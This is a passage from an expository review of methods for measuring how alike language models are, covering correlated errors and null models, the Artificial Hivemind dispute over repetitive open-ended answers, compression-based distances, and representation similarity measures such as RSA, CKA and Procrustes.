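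Goel and colleagues had checked difficulty differently and reached the opposite conclusion, that it did not significantly confound their trend. They grouped questions by how many models got them right and found that average CAPA was about the same in each group, with only a slight rise for the hardest questions. But they averaged over models of all capabilities, so the check doesn't show whether CAPA still rises with capability among equally hard questions.

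### The choice of models and null model

Jo and colleagues also showed how much the result depends on which models the evaluator includes. They found almost no excess correlation among OpenAI's models when they fitted the null model to those models alone, but the correlation appeared when they added other companies' models.

Jo and colleagues repeated the experiment with programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained 40 random forests, which combine many decision trees, and 17 programs of two other types. The forests looked unrelated when analysed alone, because the statistical fit counted any case they all got wrong as difficult. Their similarity showed only after Jo and colleagues added the other programs, and then 25 artificial ones that were right at random.

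Measuring difficulty on a separate set of models avoids this problem, but items that are hard for those models may not be hard for the models being compared. Hossain and colleagues used their small open models to estimate how hard each item was, then adjusted the frontier models' correlations for it. The average correlation barely changed on the main dataset, from 0.465 to 0.467, and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on the safety dataset. However, errors by frontier and open models had a correlation of only 0.07 on the main dataset. Difficulty for the small models is therefore a poor predictor of difficulty for frontier models, so the adjustment was unlikely to lower the correlations much.

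A flexible enough null model can explain any pattern, so making the null model more flexible doesn't settle whether models share errors. For example, three models can produce only eight combinations of right and wrong answers on an item. A null model with eight types of item, one for each combination, would fit any data perfectly and leave no excess agreement. Jo and colleagues prove this for any number of models. They also found that the remaining correlations on both leaderboards shrank toward zero as they allowed for more kinds of ability, up to 64.

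They therefore recommend using theory to decide what a null model may explain, repeating the analysis with several reasonable null models, and investigating any differences in the results. When they allowed for two kinds of ability, the HELM models still fell roughly along one line that tracked overall accuracy. They could not tell whether these models were independent or so alike that the method could not detect their similarity.

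The Hugging Face models formed two clusters, which corresponded more closely to developer and model family than to strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some monoculture. The clustering is good evidence that related models share errors, but weak evidence that separately trained models are converging, because many models on that leaderboard were adapted from others.

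### When shared difficulty is the problem

For many users, it doesn't matter whether difficulty explains the overlap. In the example with easy and hard questions, the two models fail together on 8% of the questions, twice the 4% expected from their accuracies alone. A company that uses one model to check the other will miss up to twice as many errors as it would expect. Adjusting for difficulty would make the models look independent, but the company would still miss those errors.

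A question's difficulty also depends on who answers it. If nearly every language model fails a question that most people find easy, the fit will rate it as difficult, but it could just as well be a blind spot the models share. Comparing the models' failures with people's answers to the same questions would help distinguish difficult questions from shared blind spots.

A researcher who claims that similar training causes models to make similar errors needs to correct for difficulty and show that the result holds under several null models and for different groups of models.

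### Attractive options and faulty answer keys

Difficulty can explain why two models miss the same question, but not why they choose the same wrong answer. They may do so because one wrong option is more tempting than the others. If one option attracted about 75% of the wrong answers to each four-option question, otherwise unrelated models would match about 60% of the time when both failed. Kim and colleagues found that same average on HELM. They acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to the truth than others, and that accurate models may choose those more often.

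*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often an attractive one. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. A tempting option can lead a majority to the wrong answer whether its appeal comes from the wording of the question or from a misconception in the models' training data.

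A shared preference for certain option letters can also produce matching errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) accounted for this when comparing GPT-4.1 models with three Claude models on graduate-level science questions, by using a null model that kept each model's overall pattern of wrong answers. The GPT models and the two smaller Claude models still chose the same wrong answers more often than the null model predicted. The test was small and exploratory, and it doesn't rule out attractive wrong options or flawed questions as the cause.

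Mistakes in the answer key can make models' errors look more alike as the models become more accurate. Suppose 30 of 1,000 four-option questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and two models make their real mistakes independently. If each model knows the true answer 80% of the time, the faulty key raises their error consistency from zero to about 0.09. If each knows it 95% of the time, the same key raises it to about 0.35, because correct answers to those 30 questions make up about 37% of the answers marked wrong, up from 11%. The two models will also nearly always give the same "wrong" answer to those questions.

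Evaluators can check for this by having experts review the questions that several strong models miss in the same way. The experts should also review a random sample of the other questions, since correcting only the shared failures would bias the comparison.

### Why averaging leaves shared errors

Numerical estimates show more directly what happens to shared errors when models work together. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Errors were measured in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times the true value has an error of 1, and an answer one tenth of the true value has an error of −1.

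They split each error into three parts:

error = model's overall bias + model's extra error on this item + variation in this answer

Asking the same model again changes only the last part. If A is the variance of the item errors across problems, and B is the variance between repeated answers to the same problem, then averaging N answers gives

variance of the average's error = A + B/N

For the median model, A made up 90.6% of the total. Averaging 30 answers would therefore leave about 91% of the original variance, and averaging a million would still leave 90.6%.

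Averaging 30 answers reduced the typical distance from the truth by a median of 1.7%, and by 5.4% at most. The reduction would have been 74–79% if the answers had been free of bias on each problem. When copies of a model in groups of five saw each other's answers and revised their own, two rounds of revision reduced the spread of answers by 93% but left the item error almost unchanged.

Combining different models helped somewhat more. A mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than the average for teams made up of copies of just one of them. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

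Mixtures gained so little partly because the models tended to be wrong in the same direction. All 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, pulling their answers toward about a million. After the researchers removed this trend, the models' average errors on each problem still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. If harder problems only made errors larger but left them random, the errors wouldn't correlate this way. Some models would guess too high and others too low, and averaging would cancel much of the error.

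The cause could still be the models' training data, the way the problems were written or the answer key. An audit flagged 5.5% of the problems for possible errors in the key, but removing those problems changed the average error across models by only 5.3%, so the key is not the main source. The models were fairly weak and had their reasoning modes turned off. Frontier models may make smaller errors on these problems, but averaging their answers would still remove only the part of the error that varies from answer to answer.

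## Comparing models on open-ended answers

Unlike a Fermi problem, which has a numerical answer, a request for a slogan or a short poem has no right answer. Two responses almost never match word for word, so counting identical answers would make nearly all models look unrelated. Evaluators instead have to measure how similar two texts are, then decide how much similarity to expect from unrelated writers given the same prompt.

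### From texts to a similarity score

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Give every model the same prompts, and collect several responses to each prompt under the same settings.
2. Convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The model that produces it, called an encoder, has learned to give texts with similar meanings similar numbers.
3. Calculate the similarity of pairs of responses, and average it separately for pairs from the same model and pairs from different models.
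4. Compare the averages with a baseline.

Most researchers use cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings. For embeddings a and b,

cosine similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

Two embeddings that point in the same direction score 1, and two at right angles score 0. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, though real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers rather than two.

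With 50 responses per model, each prompt gives 1,225 pairs within a model and 2,500 pairs between any two models. The average similarity within a model shows how much it repeats itself. It is also a baseline for the average between models, because responses from two copies of the same model would be about as similar as responses from one copy.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) followed this procedure with more than 70 models. They took 26,070 open-ended requests from a public collection of conversations with GPT-4 models and used 100 of them as prompts, such as "Write a metaphor involving time." Each model answered each prompt 50 times.

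In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a prompt was above 0.8. In an experiment with 42 models, rewording the prompt lowered the average only slightly, from 0.82 for responses to the same wording to 0.78 for responses to different wordings. Responses to prompts that people considered more open-ended were also only slightly more varied, with an average similarity of 0.80 compared with 0.84 for the rest.

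Jiang and colleagues compared models by pooling 1,250 responses to each prompt from 25 models, finding the 50 most similar, and counting how many models had written them. The count would be one if each model's responses resembled only its own, but it averaged about eight. In their best-known example, they reported that the 25 models' metaphors about time formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

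Jiang and colleagues named this combination of repetition within models and similarity between them the "Artificial Hivemind", and warned that it could make human thinking more uniform. They also tried min-p sampling, a way of choosing tokens designed to increase diversity, but 61% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. They concluded that developers would need to address the problem in training.

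### A stricter baseline

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) disputed much of this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They reanalysed responses that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the original models, and collected new responses from 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Their main objection is to the baseline Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with, which was the similarity of responses to unrelated prompts. Two responses to the same prompt share a topic and usually a language, a format and a rough length, all of which raise their similarity even if they express different ideas. For example, a metaphor about time as a river will score as much more similar to one about time as a thief than to an answer about oxygen.

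Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity of responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas. To identify these, they had Claude Fable 5 label the main idea of 100 responses to each of 15 prompts. They also used a clustering program to group the embeddings of responses to 50 prompts, then compared responses from different groups.

| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
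| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different prompts | 0.11 | Not given | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, all pairs, min-p sampling | Not given | 81% | 61% |

Responses to different prompts very rarely have a similarity above 0.8, but responses that give different ideas about the same prompt often do. The original pairs still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs, so some of the effect remains against this stricter baseline.

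That remaining gap doesn't show that models are unusually alike. The last row includes pairs that express the same idea, which the stricter baseline excludes, so any group of writers who sometimes had the same idea would probably also exceed that baseline. Testing whether models have the same idea more often than people do would require human responses to the same prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some through a crowdsourcing service, but discarded the data because they suspected that language models had written most of the responses.

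A high average similarity is also a poor guide to the number of ideas. Suppose that pairs of responses have an average similarity of 0.85 if they share an idea and 0.70 if they don't. If 80% of responses express the same idea and the rest each express a different one, about 64% of pairs share an idea and the overall average is 0.80. With five equally common ideas, only 20% of pairs share one, but the average falls only to 0.73. In the labelled data, a pair that shared an idea had a higher similarity than a pair that didn't about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

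The count of eight models also lacks a suitable baseline. A random draw of 50 responses from the pool would come from about 22 models, so eight is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing. But nobody knows what the count would be for 25 independent writers.

The new data suggest that models remain distinguishable. If diversity is one minus the average similarity of all pairs, counting each response paired with itself, then

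total diversity = average diversity within models + diversity between models

Averaged over 12 metaphor topics, the published figures give a total variation of 0.34, of which 0.19 is within models and 0.15 (about 44%) is between them. This corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.81 between answers from the same model and 0.65 between answers from different models. Some of the difference between models may be in format, because some answered with a list of metaphors and others with just one.

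### One dominant metaphor

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the claim about two clusters by having Claude Fable 5 record everything each response compared time to. Some responses offered several comparisons, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Time as | New responses (750) | Original authors' responses (2,150) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| Thief | 16.4% | 4.5% |
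| Weaver | 13.6% | 3.3% |

One metaphor dominates both sets, and weaving ranks third at best. The original responses came from 43 models, not the 25 in the published figure, but the pattern is so strong that a second large cluster seems unlikely.

The labels are better evidence than the cluster counts that Schaeffer and colleagues also report. Three clustering methods found 4, 5 and 42 clusters in the same set of original responses, so the count depends heavily on the method. By contrast, when a separate instance of the model relabelled 100 responses from each set without seeing the first labels, its main label matched one of the original labels for all 100 responses in one set and 96 in the other.

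If anything, this correction makes the models look more repetitive. In the new data, 85% of the 617 responses that gave a single metaphor used the river. Most of the rarer metaphors appeared only in lists of suggestions, which came from five of the 15 models. Those five models can evidently produce other metaphors but seldom use them when they give only one.

Time was also an unusually favourable example, with the highest within-model similarity of the 12 topics. In a sample of 100 responses per topic, the most common idea accounted for 68% of responses about time but 23% of those about nature.

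### Asking for variety

The study's conclusion about training rested on min-p sampling, but Schaeffer and colleagues argue that data from min-p's developers don't show that it increases diversity. Min-p's failure in the study is therefore weak evidence about other methods that work without retraining. The study tested one of these, changing the prompt, with five rewordings, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery.

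All five rewordings increased the spread of the embeddings. One measure of this spread, effective rank, estimates how many independent directions the responses vary in. With the poet prompt, it rose by 66% within models, and from 44 to 120 when all models' responses were pooled. The prompt with the largest gain also produced the shortest responses, so longer answers don't explain the result.

The evidence for a wider range of ideas is weaker. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labeller could classify. But the share it couldn't classify rose from 20% to around 40%, and the number of distinct ideas didn't increase significantly. The researchers also didn't test whether the responses were any good.

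Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that the published evidence doesn't establish the Artificial Hivemind, and leave open whether it is real. Jiang and colleagues posted a revision of their paper in October 2026, after the reanalysis appeared. They don't list the reanalysis in their references and still describe a river cluster and a weaver cluster, but they acknowledge that this picture may be too simple and that embeddings may miss some creative variation.

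### Comparing texts by compression

The results of an embedding comparison depend on what the encoder learned to treat as similar. Compression avoids the need for an encoder. A compression program shortens a text by exploiting its patterns, so if two texts share patterns, compressing them together takes less space than compressing them separately. With C(x) for the compressed length of text x, and xy for the two texts joined together, normalised compression distance is

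NCD = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes. If they have nothing in common, the joined text compresses to 900 bytes and the distance is (900 − 400) / 500 = 1. If shared patterns reduce this to 700 bytes, the distance is 0.6. Two identical texts score close to 0.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured this distance between 38 models. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of the 100 Artificial Hivemind prompts, about 190,000 in total. For every pair of models, they compared the responses one by one and averaged the distances.

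The raw distance partly reflects how often each character appears, which can vary with formatting, for example. To remove this influence, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every response 20 times and measured the distances between the shuffled versions. (In English text, a byte is usually one character.) Shuffling preserves the length of a response and the number of times each byte occurs, but destroys words and phrases. For each prompt, they then fitted a line that predicts the raw distance from the shuffled distance across all 703 pairs of models, and kept what the line didn't explain:

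adjusted distance = raw distance − (intercept + slope × shuffled distance)

A positive value means that two models' texts differ more than their characters alone would predict. The raw distance was 0.675 between Granite and Hermes and 0.678 between GPT-5.6 and Grok. After the adjustment, the first pair scored −0.047 and the second +0.013. This control scrambles the text within each response, whereas the shuffling used to calibrate scores for internal representations changes which inputs the evaluator pairs up.

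### Different writing and shared failures

Tieman and Markou wanted to know whether models that write differently also make different mistakes. They gave the same 38 models ten benchmarks with known answers, including GPQA-Diamond, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam. Each model answered every question five times, which gives up to 25 pairs of answers per question for any two models. They then calculated

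shared failure = pairs with the same wrong answer / pairs with at least one wrong answer

Their chance baseline allows for tempting wrong answers. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question match, and averaged this over questions. With w₁ and w₂ for the two models' error rates and m for this average,

expected shared failure = m × w₁w₂ / (w₁ + w₂ − w₁w₂)

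The fraction is the probability that both models are wrong, given that at least one is. The researchers then corrected the observed fraction for chance, using the same formula as for error consistency.

If both models are wrong 20% of the time, the fraction is 0.04/0.36, or 0.11. If half of wrong answers match, the expected figure is about 0.056. An observed figure of 0.20 would then give a corrected score of about 0.15.

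This baseline handles attractive wrong options better than one that assumes models choose wrong options at random. But it uses each model's overall error rate, so a mixture of easy and hard questions can still give unrelated models scores above zero. The scores are therefore better for comparing pairs of models than for showing that any one pair shares more failures than unrelated models would.

The table shows the average rank correlation between each kind of distance and corrected shared failure. A negative number means that models that differed more shared fewer failures. Both columns adjust for the two models' average accuracy and the gap between their accuracies.

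| Distance between open-ended responses | Adjusted for accuracy | Also adjusted for the other distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding distance | −0.019 | +0.160 |
| Compression distance after the shuffled-byte adjustment | −0.148 | −0.216 |
| Raw compression distance | +0.101 | Not given |
| Compression distance between shuffled responses | +0.150 | Not given |

The main result is a correlation of −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the interval excluded zero on only four. It was strongest on Humanity's Last Exam, at −0.452. Without the shuffled-byte adjustment, the overall correlation would have been positive.

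A correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ranks that remains after the adjustments, so an evaluator couldn't rely on it to choose two models that fail independently. Average corrected shared failure still fell by nearly half, from 0.167 in the fifth of pairs with the smallest adjusted distances to 0.086 in the fifth with the largest. It barely changed across the range of embedding distances.

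The result also depends on the statistical adjustments. Embedding distance and adjusted compression distance have a rank correlation of 0.79, which makes their effects hard to separate and could be why they have opposite signs in the last column. The method of adjusting for accuracy matters too. In one comparison, Tieman and Markou found a correlation of −0.143 when they adjusted for accuracy ranks but only −0.026 when they used a simple linear adjustment.

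Another possible explanation is that models with a common ancestor or similar training data may both write alike and make the same mistakes. The main analysis doesn't adjust for developer or model family. Even if this explanation is right, the measure could still be useful to someone who doesn't know how the models were trained. A more direct test would be to build teams from models with large distances between them and see whether they make fewer errors, which Tieman and Markou leave for later work.

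### Maps of model behaviour

With a distance for every pair of models, researchers can draw a map on which similar models lie close together. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, did this for 32 models from six families, ranging from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model gave one response to each of 10,000 prompts from 13 benchmarks. With e₁ and e₂ for the embeddings of two models' responses to the same prompt, their main distance is

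distance = mean over prompts of ‖e₁ − e₂‖

where the bars denote ordinary straight-line distance. They checked the result with two other constructions:

| Distance | What it compares | Models whose nearest neighbour is from the same family | Rank correlation with the main distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main distance | Responses to the same prompt | 21 of 32 | 1.00 |
| Compressed profile | The main pattern in how the distance between two models varies across prompts | 17 of 32 | 0.92 |
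| Gromov–Wasserstein | Distances among each model's own responses | 14 of 32 | 0.77 |

The Gromov–Wasserstein comparison starts with a table for each model showing how much each pair of its responses differs. A program then looks for the matching of responses that makes two models' tables as similar as possible, even if it pairs responses to different prompts. This compares the overall shape of two sets of responses without assuming that their embeddings are aligned. It takes so much computation that Qiao and colleagues used only 256 of the prompts.

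GPT-2 was the clearest outlier in the main analysis, with an average distance of about 88.5 from the other models. The closest pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini, were 6.8 apart. Newer models tended to be closer to models from other families. This trend appeared with all three distances and with three other encoders, for which the correlation between release date and distance ranged from −0.52 to −0.55. Comparing the embeddings of individual tokens gave almost the same ranking of model pairs as the main distance, with a correlation of 0.98.

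These checks make it unlikely that the trend comes from one encoder or one formula, but they don't show that models are developing the same style or ideas. The prompts come from benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and most have right answers. As models become more accurate, more of their responses will contain the same correct answer, which should bring the responses' embeddings closer together. Qiao and colleagues didn't check which responses were correct, so they can't separate this effect from other kinds of convergence. An evaluator could do so and repeat the analysis on questions that both models got wrong, or use prompts that have no right answer.

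The outliers may also exaggerate the trend. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the other outlier, Qwen 2.5 72B, is older than most of the models in the study. Recalculating the trend without them would show how much it depends on them.

Two responses from the same model to the same prompt would also differ. With only one response per prompt from each model, there is no way to tell how much of the distance between two similar models is this random variation.

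## Comparing internal representations

Qiao and colleagues could measure the distance between two models' responses because they used the same encoder to turn both into numbers. The models' internal representations don't come from a shared encoder, so evaluators usually compare the relations among inputs within each model, such as which inputs lie close together, instead of comparing the numbers directly.

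### Choosing inputs, a layer and a token

The evaluator runs the same inputs through both models and records each model's activations at a chosen layer in a table, with one row per input. The evaluator then centres the two tables and computes a measure of their similarity. Most of these steps involve a choice that can change the score.

A language model produces a row of numbers for every token, so the evaluator has to reduce each text to one row. In *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues compared 43 models using the last token of each sentence. In models that read from left to right, this is the only token whose representation can reflect the whole sentence. The evaluator can also average the rows of all the tokens.

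The measured similarity between two models also depends on which layers an evaluator compares. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on different datasets had similar early layers but not similar later ones. When two models have different numbers of layers, an evaluator can compare layers at the same relative depth, such as layer 12 of 24 and layer 20 of 40.

Picking the best-scoring layer of each model instead would favour models with more layers, which have more chances at a high score. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) looked at how closely speech models' representations matched the acoustics of vowels. They estimate that picking the best layer accounted for 46% of the models' lead over simpler methods with only one layer.

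Centring means subtracting from each column its average over all inputs. This changes the inner products between inputs but not the distances between them. Without centring, a neuron that is highly active for every input could make all the inputs look alike.

### Why neurons can't be matched one to one

The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. If two neurons swap places and keep their connections, the network's outputs stay the same. The scale is partly arbitrary too, because doubling a neuron's activity and halving the weights that read from it has no effect on the next layer. More generally, if X is the table of representations, W contains the next layer's weights and A is any invertible matrix, then

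XW = (XA)(A⁻¹W)

so the next layer can receive exactly the same information from very different numbers.

Distances between inputs are more stable, because rotating a representation doesn't change them. For example, a quarter turn moves an input from (3, 4) to (−4, 3) but leaves it 5 units away from an input at (0, 0).

Individual neurons may correspond in some networks. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove that if two networks' representations match up to a linear map at two adjacent layers, the neurons the task requires must also match one to one, apart from their order and scale. If a task can't be solved with fewer than 300 of a layer's 1,000 neurons, at least 30% of the layer's neurons must have a counterpart in the other network. But the exact theorem assumes a perfect linear match, and the evaluator would still have to find out which neurons correspond.

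### Four measures

Let X and Y be the centred tables for two models, with n rows each. The number of columns can differ.

**RSA** correlates the distances between inputs in X with those in Y, over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of inputs. Researchers typically use Spearman's correlation, which compares the ranks of the distances rather than their sizes. RSA doesn't specify which distance to use, so the evaluator has to choose one and report it.

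**Linear CKA** uses inner products instead of distances. The inner product of two rows is the sum of the products of their matching entries. With Kᵢⱼ for the inner product of rows i and j in X, and Lᵢⱼ for the same quantity in Y,

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√Σ Kᵢⱼ² × √Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

This is the formula for cosine similarity, applied to two whole tables of inner products. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) also describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the tables. CKA runs from 0 to 1.

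**Orthogonal Procrustes** rotates and, if necessary, reflects one table to bring it as close as possible to the other. The evaluator first scales both tables so that their squared entries sum to one. The squared distance is then

distance² = min over rotations and reflections Q of ‖XQ − Y‖²

where the bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2. If the models have different numbers of neurons, the evaluator has to bring the tables to the same width first.

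**Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap** compares only which inputs are closest to each other. If Nₖ(i) is the set of the k inputs closest to input i in the first model, and Mₖ(i) is the same set in the second, then

overlap = mean over inputs of |Nₖ(i) ∩ Mₖ(i)| / k

If two models share seven of an input's ten closest neighbours, that input scores 0.7. The score depends on k, the number of neighbours compared, and is always 1 when k covers all the other inputs. The researchers who proposed that models are converging used k = 10, according to *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026).

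### Which differences each measure ignores

| Measure | Rotation | Rescaling the whole table | Any invertible linear map | Any change that keeps the order of distances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spearman RSA | Ignored | Ignored | Counted | Ignored |
| Neighbour overlap | Ignored | Ignored | Counted | Ignored |
| Linear CKA | Ignored | Ignored | Counted | Counted |
| Procrustes, after scaling | Ignored | Ignored | Counted | Counted |
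| Canonical correlation analysis | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Counted |

The measures in the first two rows assume straight-line distances. The last row is an older measure, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the combinations of neurons in the two models that correlate most strongly. Its result does not change under any invertible linear map of a representation, even one that stretches it in some directions and squeezes it in others.

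Some measures ignore invertible linear maps because the next layer can undo them. Kornblith and colleagues prove that such a measure becomes useless when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. Unless some inputs' activations are exact linear combinations of others', a linear map can then turn any arrangement of the inputs into any other. Comparing layers with 4,096 neurons on 1,000 prompts would therefore give every pair of models the same score. They also point out that the activations of networks trained from different random starting weights tend to vary most in similar directions, and CCA discards this information.

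RSA and neighbour overlap have the same entries in the table, but overlap depends on fewer comparisons. RSA compares the distance between inputs 1 and 2 with the distance between inputs 3 and 4, while overlap only compares distances from the same input. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites a proof that, if there are no ties, two models have perfect overlap at every k exactly when they rank the distances from each input in the same order. The distances themselves can still be very different. This matters for the convergence dispute because *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found weaker convergence when it required closer agreement on distances.

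RSA, CKA and Procrustes normally treat the space around the inputs as flat. *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) gives the example of a flat sheet and the same sheet rolled up. Distances along the sheet are identical, but CKA and Procrustes would score the two as very different. The paper's alternative compares how each network stretches the space around each input. This can reveal differences that the usual measures miss, but it requires knowing how a network responds to small changes in its inputs, not just its representation of each input.

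### Four inputs on a line

Suppose one model places four inputs at 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1, 3 and 20. The six distances are

| Pair of inputs | First model | Second model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 4 | 17 |
| 2 and 4 | 6 | 19 |
| 1 and 4 | 7 | 20 |

The order of input pairs by similarity is the same in both models, so Spearman RSA is 1. Each input also has the same nearest neighbours in both models, so neighbour overlap is 1 for any k.

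For CKA, centring turns the positions into −2.75, −1.75, 0.25 and 4.25 for the first model and −6, −5, −3 and 14 for the second. With only one number per input, linear CKA equals the square of the ordinary correlation:

CKA = 84² / (28.75 × 266) = 0.92

The 84 is the sum of the products of matching positions, and the other two numbers are the sums of squared positions. The next table adds two versions of the second model, one with every position multiplied by ten and one with the first two inputs swapped.

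| Second model's positions | Spearman RSA | Neighbour overlap (k = 1) | Linear CKA | Squared Procrustes distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 10, 30, 70 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 3, 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 1, 0, 3, 7 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

Under CKA and Procrustes, the model with swapped inputs is slightly closer to the original than the model with the distant fourth input is. RSA and neighbour overlap reverse the order. The measures capture different properties, so neither ranking is wrong. Overlap is suitable for checking whether a search would return the same neighbours, and CKA or Procrustes for comparing relative distances.

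A single distant input can affect CKA much more in a large set of inputs than in a small one. With 1,000 inputs on a line, moving a typical one far enough away would reduce linear CKA almost to zero. RSA and neighbour overlap would barely change, because the move affects only 999 of the 499,500 pairwise distances.

### Joining two networks

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representations. The evaluator joins the first layers of one network to the last layers of another with a small new layer, then trains only the new layer. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the stitching penalty as

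penalty = error of the stitched network − error of the network that supplied the last layers

If the original network gets 5% of images wrong and the stitched one gets 6% wrong, the penalty is one percentage point. The new layer has to be simple, or it could learn to solve the task itself instead of translating between the two networks.

A small stitching penalty shows that the representations are compatible, but not that they are similar. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that connecting a late layer of one small image network to a much earlier layer of another could still give accurate results. They suspect that the connecting layer doesn't recreate what the second network normally receives. If the first network has already recognised a dog, for example, the connecting layer only has to produce numbers that lead the second network to answer "dog". Stitching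 is therefore most useful for testing compatibility, such as when a developer wants to replace part of a network.

### Testing the measures

To test which measures detect meaningful differences, researchers need pairs of representations whose similarity they already partly know. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposed that a measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do, but not much to changes that don't.

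They tested the first requirement on BERT, a language model from 2018. They deleted directions from its final layer, starting with those in which inputs varied least, until each measure showed a larger difference between the original and reduced layers than between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting weights. They also trained a simple classifier on the remaining directions to judge whether sentences were positive or negative. Its accuracy was 80% before any deletions, and guessing would give 50%.

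| Measure | Directions deleted before the measure detected the change | Classifier's accuracy by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA failed to detect the loss for so long because it gives most weight to the directions with the largest variance. Suppose a representation has a variance of 10 in one direction and 1 in each of 30 others. Deleting those 30 removes 75% of the total variance, but CKA between the original and what remains is still √(10² / (10² + 30 × 1²)), or 0.88. The squared Procrustes distance between them is 1, on a scale from 0 to 2.

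Projection-weighted CCA detected the change earliest but failed the second requirement. By this measure, layer 7 in one copy of BERT was further from layer 7 in another copy than from any other layer in its own network. Procrustes did consistently well in Ding and colleagues' tests on layers and deleted directions.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, found that they could often change CKA easily without changing what a network does. For example, with the four inputs on a line, if the next step only checks whether an input lies above 5, both models give the same four answers even though CKA is 0.92. They would still do so if the last input were at 1,000. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives how adding enough irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical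 representations also lowers CKA.

Two networks with a low CKA may therefore still work the same way, and Ding's results show that networks with a high CKA may contain different information.

### The ReSi benchmark

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of similarity measures. It tests 24 measures on 14 network architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). Two of its six tests check whether models with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy or in their outputs. Three check whether a measure can separate groups of models trained in different ways. The last checks whether layers of one network are less similar the farther apart they are.

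The table gives the results for BERT on movie reviews, where 1 is a perfect score on every test. Jaccard similarity is closely related to neighbour overlap. It divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct inputs in the two lists combined, so two lists of ten with seven neighbours in common score 7/13, or 0.54.

| Test | CKA | RSA | Procrustes | Jaccard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
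| Difference in accuracy | −0.06 | −0.23 | −0.14 | 0.17 |
| Difference in output probabilities | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Training on correct or random labels | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Training with clues that give away the label | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Training on altered copies of the data | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

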